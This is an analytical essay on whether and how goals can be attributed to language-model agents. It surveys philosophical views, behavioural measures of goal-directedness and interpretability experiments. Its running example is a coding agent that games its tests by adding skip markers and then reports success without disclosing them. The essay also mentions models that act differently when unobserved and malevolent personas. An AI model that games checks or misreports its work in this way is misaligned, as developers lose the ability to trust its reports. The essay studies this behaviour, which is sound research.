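A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed that it was at 18. If this is enough for having a goal, then goals are so common that finding one in a language model is unsurprising. DeVita raises a similar objection in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, arguing that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

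Dennett's answer is that attributing beliefs and goals to a system has to help us predict something we couldn't have predicted anyway. He imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern stays where it is, but we already knew it would. Attributing goals to a thermostat is only slightly more useful, since "it switches the boiler on below 20 degrees" covers everything it does. If the thermostat gains more sensors, several ways of heating the house and the ability to order its own fuel, talking about what it wants becomes steadily more useful. Dennett saw no sharp point at which the system starts to have real beliefs. This makes having a goal a matter of degree, which some people will find hard to accept, but it answers the objection that goals are too easy to attribute. A developer who knows what a coding agent is trying to achieve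 can anticipate its commands in a program the agent has never seen, and no comparably short description of the network would let her do that.

Ned Block disputed the other half of the idea, that the right behaviour is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the person replies, it looks up one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as the people who wrote its entries, yet Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, two systems could behave identically even though only one has beliefs and desires.

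Dennett replied that nobody could build the machine. If a person could type any of a million sensible sentences at each turn, a conversation with twenty such turns could go in (10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that can hold such a conversation must therefore produce its replies in some way that needs less storage, and its success is evidence of that internal organisation.

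This reply is persuasive about actual machines. A language model is far too small to be Block's table, just as DeepMind's chess network is too small to store the positions it meets. But interpretationists are trying to explain what it is to have a belief, and a machine that could never be built can still be a counterexample to their explanation. Someone who shares Block's reaction should treat well-predicted behaviour as evidence of goals, but should also want to look inside the model.

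### Two goals that fit one run

Even an interpretationist has to choose between attributions, and the log of the coding agent's run fits more than one. Perhaps the agent wants the tests to pass, or perhaps it wants to look successful. A skipped test hasn't passed, so the first desire explains the agent's behaviour only if the agent also believes that a skip is as good as a pass. The second explains it only if the agent believes that the developer won't ask about the skips. An interpreter can make almost any desire fit the behaviour by adjusting the beliefs that go with it, which is why Davidson's interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together.

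The rule for updating on evidence shows how little the run contributes:

odds after the run = odds before the run × (probability of the run if it wants passing tests ÷ probability of the run if it wants to look successful)

If the run has a probability of 0.2 under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Anyone who is convinced after reading the log that the agent was trying to look good must have suspected it beforehand.

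Other situations would separate the two, although not every change would.

| New situation | If it wants the tests to pass | If it wants to look successful |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counts skips as failures | Stops skipping | Stops skipping |
| The developer will read only the closing message | Still works on the suite | May report success without doing the work |
| Nobody will ever see the result | Still works on the suite | Has no reason to do anything |

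These predictions assume that the agent believes what it is told about its situation. Researchers have used the same idea to build formal measures of how well a candidate goal predicts behaviour across many situations.

Tests might not be able to decide between some rival attributions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person could make different errors but predict equally well overall. He thought that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. Lewis disagreed, holding that some contents are more natural than others and that this can decide between the interpretations. The disagreement matters less than it might seem to anyone worried about what an agent will do next, because two goals that lead to the same conduct in every possible situation are equally safe or dangerous.

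Another rival explanation, from the design stance, is that the agent produces clean test reports because training rewarded them. The agent could still have a goal, since rewarding such reports could have given it a desire for them. *Tools, agents and sycophantic things* recommends moving between the design and intentional stances, or mixing them, depending on what one is trying to explain. Blocking the skip markers would help distinguish the two explanations, because only an agent with the desire is likely to look for another way to produce clean reports.

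### The right kind of intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject a claim that Lederman and Mahowald hoped to establish. They argue that a system's outputs have literal meanings only if the system has certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, so their outputs are meaningless. They also reject the reply that a model's outputs could get their meanings from human speakers if the model deferred to those speakers.

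Both papers assume that a certain kind of meaning requires intentions, but they draw opposite conclusions. Lederman and Mahowald think models sometimes achieve this kind of meaning, as with the name Quillback, and infer that models have the intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack the intentions and infer that they don't achieve it. An interpretationist will say that a model has the intentions if attributing them best explains its outputs, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye's denial can't persuade her unless it comes with a better explanation. Someone already convinced that models intend nothing will be equally unpersuaded by an explanation that appeals to intentions.

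The intentions that give words their meaning are more sophisticated than many goals. A rat that presses a lever to get food has a goal, but it doesn't mean anything by pressing the lever. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the agent's closing message was not a lie, because it wasn't an assertion. The agent could still have been trying to produce a clean report, or even to get the developer to stop asking for changes.

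### Whose goal is it?

So far "the agent" has meant whatever has the goal, but that could be any of several things. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that a model is best seen as playing a character, and that beliefs and desires belong to the character. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object at the start. A model playing the same role may not have settled on an object, so if the user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On their account, the model keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

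Something similar may be true of the coding agent. An investigator could regenerate the closing message twenty times from the last step of the run. If ten of the messages disclosed the skips, it would be hard to argue that the agent had already decided to hide them when it added the markers. Such instability is also a problem for anyone building a deception detector.

Behaviour can do harm even if it is role play. An agent that plays a careless programmer leaves real faults in the program, and Shanahan and his colleagues made the same point about characters that try to preserve themselves. Roles also vary in depth. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but that a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not.

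In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers tries to identify what we interact with when we talk to a language model, while leaving open whether it has a mind. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, and he defines "quasi-desire" in the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. We can predict what an agent will do without deciding this, but the decision is harder to put off when we ask whether the agent deserves blame.

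Chalmers considers four candidates for the bearer of these states:

- *The model*, meaning the network defined by its design and weights. He rejects it because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces wildly different behaviour in different contexts.

- *The hardware*. One conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may serve many conversations at once.

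- *The virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts although no single computer holds it.

- *The thread*, which is a series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another. Chalmers prefers this candidate because a company may switch models partway through.

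A coding run fits the last two descriptions well, since the harness sends the whole history with every query. If the harness used a cheaper model to write the final message, the agent that added the skip markers and the agent that failed to mention them would be one thread but two virtual instances. Neither instance need have had the goal of hiding the markers. The second might have summarised a history in which the test suite showed no failures.

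Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation, because he thinks the transcript and the shared weights are too weak a link between one forward pass and the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the view that the characters in these conversations can be minds with some psychological continuity. Beckmann and Butlin point out that Birch omits another link, since each pass also draws on stored activations from earlier tokens. They tested this on Qwen 3 32B after a long conversation had led it to take on the character of a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies, it called itself a language model every time. The experiment is small, but it shows that the character's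 persistence depended on more than the wording of the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin therefore add to the list of candidates the *persona*, a stable set of dispositions that a model can adopt in many conversations. Their evidence includes models that were trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then behaved malevolently in unrelated conversations. Goldstein and Lederman's three standing desires don't predict this behaviour, but a persona with its own desires does. It is less certain that personas have clear boundaries. The main study of how they are arranged inside models covered 275 roles in fairly small models.

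An interpretationist attributes a desire to whichever entity makes behaviour most predictable, and that choice affects what a developer should conclude from the skipped tests. If the desire to look successful belongs to a persona that training built into the model, she should expect it in other people's runs whenever that persona is active. If it belongs only to the thread, it ended with the thread, and a fresh run on the same three failing tests might well repair the program.

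## Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour

An interpretationist deciding which of two goals to attribute to an agent needs to know how well each one predicts what the agent does. After a single run this is mostly guesswork, but a researcher can measure it over hundreds of runs. The result can also help the researcher decide whether the agent is pursuing any goal. The measures described here use only the agent's behaviour, so researchers can apply them to an agent that writes no reasoning.

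### Predicting better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) gave Dennett's intentional stance a mathematical form. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. They define behaviour as directed at a utility function to the extent that one can predict the system's choices by assuming it is optimising that function.

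Real agents make mistakes, so the hypothesis has to allow for some. For every level of success that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, this gives each option the probability:

p(option) = exp(β × expected utility of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all options

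If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best option. With *n* options, the score is:

goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(option chosen) − ln(1/n)]

The second logarithm is what random guessing would achieve, so the score measures improvement over chance, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). When a task involves several choices, the score is the sum of the terms for each choice.

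Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten. The best β predicts exactly this rate, which gives an average log probability of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the score is the difference, 0.368.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average log probability | Score (nats) |
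|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 10 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 8 times in 10 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 9 times in 10 | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| Always | 0 | 0.693 |

The score is closely related to the likelihood ratio used to update on evidence. If the mouse makes ten choices and nine are towards the cheese, the total is 3.68 nats. Since e^3.68 is about 40, this record is about 40 times as probable for a mouse that seeks cheese with 90 per cent reliability as for one that moves at random.

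A mouse that *avoids* the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.368, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

When the goal is unknown, a researcher can search many utility functions for the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent crosses from one corner to another along a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell because a larger target is easier to reach, but the best score found by the search stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted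 its behaviour better than the true goal did. Such a search can therefore return a narrower goal than the one the designers set.

The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it will score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. Suppose the agent that skipped the tests can influence the developer's opinion only through the test report. If it wanted the developer's approval, it would score at least as high for wanting a certain kind of report as for wanting approval.

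The choice of what to measure matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A researcher has to pick outcomes in the world, such as the state of the developer's files, and be able to try different ways of acting in that environment.

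### Agents and devices

A goal may beat random guessing and still be a poor explanation, because some simpler mechanism might predict the behaviour equally well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a comparison that takes this into account. They describe a system in two ways, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that acts to achieve a goal, and use Bayes' rule to decide between the descriptions. If both are equally likely at the start, then:

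probability of an agent = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

In the simulation, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent heading for one of the balloons, or as a device following a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are more than 10¹⁴ such tables, so the device description can fit a great many paths, but it gives each one little probability.

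A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, as it was for Dennett. Orseau and colleagues also consider the network that proposes moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. This network plays well even without the program's search through future positions. Listing its weights would take a very long time, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves. On their account, a system that only reacts to its current input can still clearly be an agent.

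Whether an observer attributes a goal to an agent depends on which mechanisms the observer has thought of that could produce its behaviour. Someone who knew a short rule that produced the agent's moves in a game would have less reason to describe it as trying to win.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A mouse may miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell, not because it doesn't want cheese. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

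goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and the model's towers average 16.5. The model achieves 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could gain over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

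To estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested those abilities separately. In the tower task, the model gets only noisy measurements of each block but may measure as often as it likes. The researchers therefore had it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks with errors of that size. In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while random actions sometimes replaced its own and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The fourth task added noisy measurements to the third.

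Most of the eight models, tested in March and April 2025, did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

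These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early may be pursuing that background goal effectively, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt.

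Agents can also pursue a goal too far. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer in situations where a sensible agent would have stopped or questioned the task. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8 per cent of cases. This is compatible with the results from the block tasks, because an agent can be careless in carrying out a request and also fail to consider whether it should carry it out.

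### Is there an objective fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these numbers measures an objective property of an agent. Several of their arguments use variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so nobody can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so strictly speaking every way of behaving is equally directed at the cheese. This objection seems minor, because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal and say that the system may still have one.

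Their next case, in which a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, is harder to dismiss. The mouse's moves lead through different states to the same end, so whether they affect the outcome depends on how the researcher describes the outcome. The agent that skipped the tests was in a similar position, since adding skip markers and repairing the program both lead to a report with no failures. If the researcher records only whether the report is clean, the agent's choice to add markers is no evidence about whether it wanted a clean report. Recording how long the agent took as well would make that choice evidence that it wanted a clean report quickly.

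Goals can also be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. For any goal, someone can add a further condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers could define goals precisely enough to settle such questions outside toy examples.

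Goal pursuit is also harder to measure when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide what to do, each mouse has to consider what the other is thinking, including what the other thinks about *it*. Methods for solving such games exist, but the calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measures designed for one agent in a passive environment don't account for these interactions, although real agents work with people and increasingly with one another.

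Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system avoids these difficulties. A mouse that only registers that it is looking for something yellow may still be looking for cheese, so part of what makes cheese its goal may lie outside its head. Different systems may also implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the probes did no better than guessing.

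I don't think the experiment supports much of the conclusion. I doubt that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all, and the probes read the network's raw weights, not its activity while running. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe could explain the failure, although they think there is a deeper reason.

Their other arguments do show that a score is relative to a description, because a researcher has to choose the outcomes, the options and the range of situations before calculating it. After that, the researcher has no control over whether the predictions come true. If "it wants a clean report" correctly predicts what an agent will do on a hundred new programs, the prediction is useful even though someone else might have described the outcomes differently. Attributing a more specific goal also gives more specific predictions. For example, we can offer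 a mouse mozzarella to find out whether it wants cheddar or any cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this reply. They accept that the measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. However, they note that how people use agents keeps changing, so current simulations may not resemble future uses. Developers will therefore have to extrapolate from what they have observed, and attributing a goal is one way to do that.

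### What observed behaviour leaves open

Such extrapolation is limited even under generous assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, that this model is accurate wherever we have observed the agent, and that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best. At first, they also assume that we know what the agent is trying to maximise. They ask which choices we could rule out in a situation we haven't observed.

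In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two-fifths of the patients have good blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for everyone. Over all patients, A works for 40 per cent and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has observed how the other three-fifths would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. The AI must have some belief about this, and at least two beliefs fit everything it has done.

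| | A succeeds | B succeeds | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the new drug, on one causal model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the new drug, on another | 80% | 40% | A |

We know what the AI wants, and we know that it is competent, but we can't say which treatment it will choose.

In this simple case, the condition for ruling out a treatment is easy to state. Let *p* be the share of observed patients who already had good blood pressure, and *r* the success rate of a treatment among them. For the patients taking the new drug, the AI might expect the treatment to succeed at any rate between:

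lowest = p × r

highest = p × r + (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.4, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 for A and 0.4 to 1 for B. These overlap, so either treatment might look better to the AI. If nine-tenths of the observed patients had already had good blood pressure, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.9 to 1, and we could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. An agent's past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do in a new situation when it has often been in similar ones.

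Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments narrows the ranges, which is a reason to test a coding agent with many different obstacles. They also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed, but we don't know how it has interpreted the change, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any choice. The same is true if training gave the agent a substitute for the goal we think it has, unless we can assume something about how closely the two are related. Finally, they define an AI's intention to be fair by whether it believes that the result would have been the same for a person from another group, and any behaviour is compatible with such an intention. Behaviour can at least narrow what the AI believes about the harm it causes to a range.

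Arghal and colleagues conclude from their grid-world experiments that researchers have to examine an agent's internal states as well as its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues' results support this, because even unlimited observation of the medical AI treating its original patients wouldn't reveal which causal model it was using.

### Preferences that don't change effort

Everitt and colleagues measured how hard models work towards goals they are given. Models may also have goals of their own, and researchers have looked for these by asking models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The choices are consistent, and some are disturbing, such as choosing to save people of certain nationalities over others.

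Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they chose. They had each of seven models choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or adopting a particular policy, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. Then they entered the models in writing competitions. They told each model that if its essay won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its own ranking. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcome.

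Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
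| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models clearly improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome did not clearly improve it in any. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving a thousand lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The models may have ignored the incentives because they saw that the sponsor was fictional. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, argues against this, since harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the writing. When the models were allowed to reason, they seldom expressed suspicion about the scenario. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, but allowing it on the essay task made no difference, so the models weren't ignoring the incentives just because they couldn't reason about them.

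Zhou and Ackerman infer that misaligned preferences found in this way are probably not a safety concern, but that goes too far. An agent that allocates medical aid among countries would be choosing between outcomes, as in the original test, and a preference for some nationalities could do harm there even if it didn't improve the agent's writing. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that the rankings are general desires, which would affect anything the model does that could bring about what it wants. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest current models, and effort is hard to measure on many tasks. They report that urging models to try harder did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, presumably because models already do their best on them.

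In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models behave as if they were motivated. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, they had the models choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41). Telling a model that a task was meaningless made its answers shorter and worse.

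The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the choice test, Nahum and colleagues stopped each model once it had named its choice, so the test shows that two kinds of stated preference agree. The correlation between motivation ratings and quality compares different tasks, and a low rating may be a forecast of poor performance. For example, a model that says it isn't motivated to count to a billion would in fact do it badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would bring about. When Nahum and colleagues promised a reward of 1,000 dollars, models became more likely to choose the task but did not consistently do it better.

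### Scoring an agent that doesn't deliberate

None of these measures requires the agent to compare options. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex gets the full 0.69 nats, so a high score is not evidence of deliberation.

A model's choices can be quite predictable when it writes no reasoning. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four qualities such as safety and durability. They used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each quality. These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices in new cases. Averaging the published figures separately for each reasoning setting gives about 83 per cent with reasoning off and 78 per cent with it on, although much of the difference comes from one family of models.

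The models were worse at explaining their choices. The quality a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice, according to the weights, only 61 per cent of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni found that removing the quality picked out by the weights changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the quality the model had named. An agent's past choices may therefore be a better guide to its behaviour than the reasons it gives. However, the weights describe how a model pursued an aim set by the prompt, and are not evidence that it had an aim of its own.

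Measures of effort need particular care with agents that act without deliberating. If researchers measure a model's abilities with reasoning on and then give it a larger task with reasoning off, it may seem to be slacking when in fact it can't work out the answer without writing out the steps. They would have to test its abilities with reasoning off too.

Goal pursuit is harder to distinguish from habit, because both can get the same score in familiar situations. Researchers have to change what the actions lead to, much as psychologists do when they devalue an outcome. For example, a developer could change the testing software so that it counts skipped tests as failures and says so in its output, which means that only repairing the code produces a clean report. An agent pursuing a clean report that chooses the repair nine times in ten scores 0.37 nats for that goal. An agent that adds skip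 markers out of habit nine times in ten also scores 0.37, because the standard formula counts consistently missing a goal as much as consistently reaching it. This test therefore needs the signed version of the formula, which gives the habitual agent a negative score.

Even a score of plus 0.37 would not show whether the agent compared the repair with the markers during the run. It might instead have learned in training to start repairing code whenever the output states that skips count as failures.

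## Looking for goals inside the model

The mechanistic criterion looks inside the network for what separates an agent that repairs the program to get a clean report from one that has only learned to respond that way. It attributes a goal to an agent if the agent has an internal state that meets four conditions:

1. The state represents an outcome.

2. It causes the agent's actions.

3. It does so across varied situations.

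4. Changing it to represent another outcome redirects the agent's behaviour towards that outcome.

### What the conditions are for

The first condition depends on what makes a state a representation. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information principle, a state represents cats if it tends to be active when there are cats in the input. On a use principle, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats, such as looking for them. Information is a poor guide to goals, because a goal usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and a state can't respond to something that hasn't happened. The content of a goal must therefore come largely from use. Ward (2026) argues that treating the states that shape a system's behaviour as representations helps to explain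 how the system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary.

The second condition excludes information that the network stores but never acts on. The third excludes a state whose only effect is to produce a skip marker whenever a test fails. Deciding how varied the situations must be takes judgement, since a person who wants to impress people only at work still has a goal.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. Damaging almost any important part of the network would stop the agent from adding skip markers, but this would show only that the agent needed that part. Stronger evidence would come from replacing the state with one that represents a working program. If the agent then repaired the code, and found another repair when the obvious one was blocked, it would be hard to deny that the state had set its goal. An agent could still have a goal and fail this test, because if several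 parts of the network each represent the goal, changing one of them may have no effect.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually start by training a probe on activations labelled with the fact they are interested in. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, most of the models that Ma and Rui studied made almost no use of the rhyme that probes could read at the line break. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with its target. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It had learned from affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, so it wasn't detecting truth in general.

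To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether its behavior changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They can also add a pattern that a probe has associated with a particular label. Chalmers describes how researchers altered the activations of the network trained on Othello moves so that a probe's output for one square changed from a black tile to a white one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board.

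A successful intervention may still not meet the third condition. In another of Chalmers's examples, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

### A language model agent in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues used probes and patching on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a marked square. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly in writing, and chose to go up, down, left or right. The model therefore acted only after written reasoning, but the researchers recorded its activations both before and after it reasoned.

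The agent made an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was probably not relying on quirks of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed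 that a door requires a key. In either case, the agent's moves don't show whether getting the key was one of its goals or whether a key simply triggers movement towards it.

To find out what the agent believed about the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict what was on each square, producing a decoded map. Using activations from just before the model reasoned, a small neural network probe correctly identified 75.7 per cent of squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1 per cent. The decoded maps were blurred, with the agent and the goal each spread over several neighbouring squares. But even on the largest grids, the probe's top predictions for their positions were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

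On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. On the largest grids, about 213 moves in every 1,000 were mistakes, and about 128 of those were right on the decoded grid. If someone walks to the wrong place because she is mistaken about where the station is, she still has the goal of reaching the station, and Arghal and colleagues interpret the agent's mistakes in the same way.

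This interpretation has a problem, because on almost every kind of grid the real layout predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong according to the decoded map, 86.6 per cent on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest were right on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they had reduced each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also lets more moves count as right. The probe may have recovered a degraded copy of the information the agent acted on.

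After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the next move became easier to predict. A separate probe, trained to predict ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. Longer sequences were easier to predict before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This suggests that the model had a rough plan before it wrote anything, although information about the goal's general direction would also be enough to beat random guessing.

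The interventions mostly failed. The researchers made pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's choice in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did, though the main text says this worked only at certain text positions and the appendix reports no such limit. Even this success shows little, because replacing every layer's activations for the words that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The study provides evidence that the agent represents where the goal is, but doesn't identify a state that meets the second or fourth condition.

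### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers have much better causal evidence from small networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks learn from reward, have no built-in model of what their moves do, and produce no text.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the network would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan, which improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

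The researchers then tried to change the plan. In 200 puzzles with a short and a long path for the player, they altered the network's activations by adding patterns that marked the short path as unused and the start of the long one as chosen. The network then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in about 30 per cent of cases. Attempts to change the route of a box instead succeeded in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases.

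Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan directly from the network's activations, without a probe. The activations are arranged in channels, each laid out like a map of the board. For example, a high value on a square in one channel means that a box there will go right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove it. If a box has two equally good routes, they suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

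This is close to deliberation about means. The network represents two courses of action, and the strength of each affects which one it takes.

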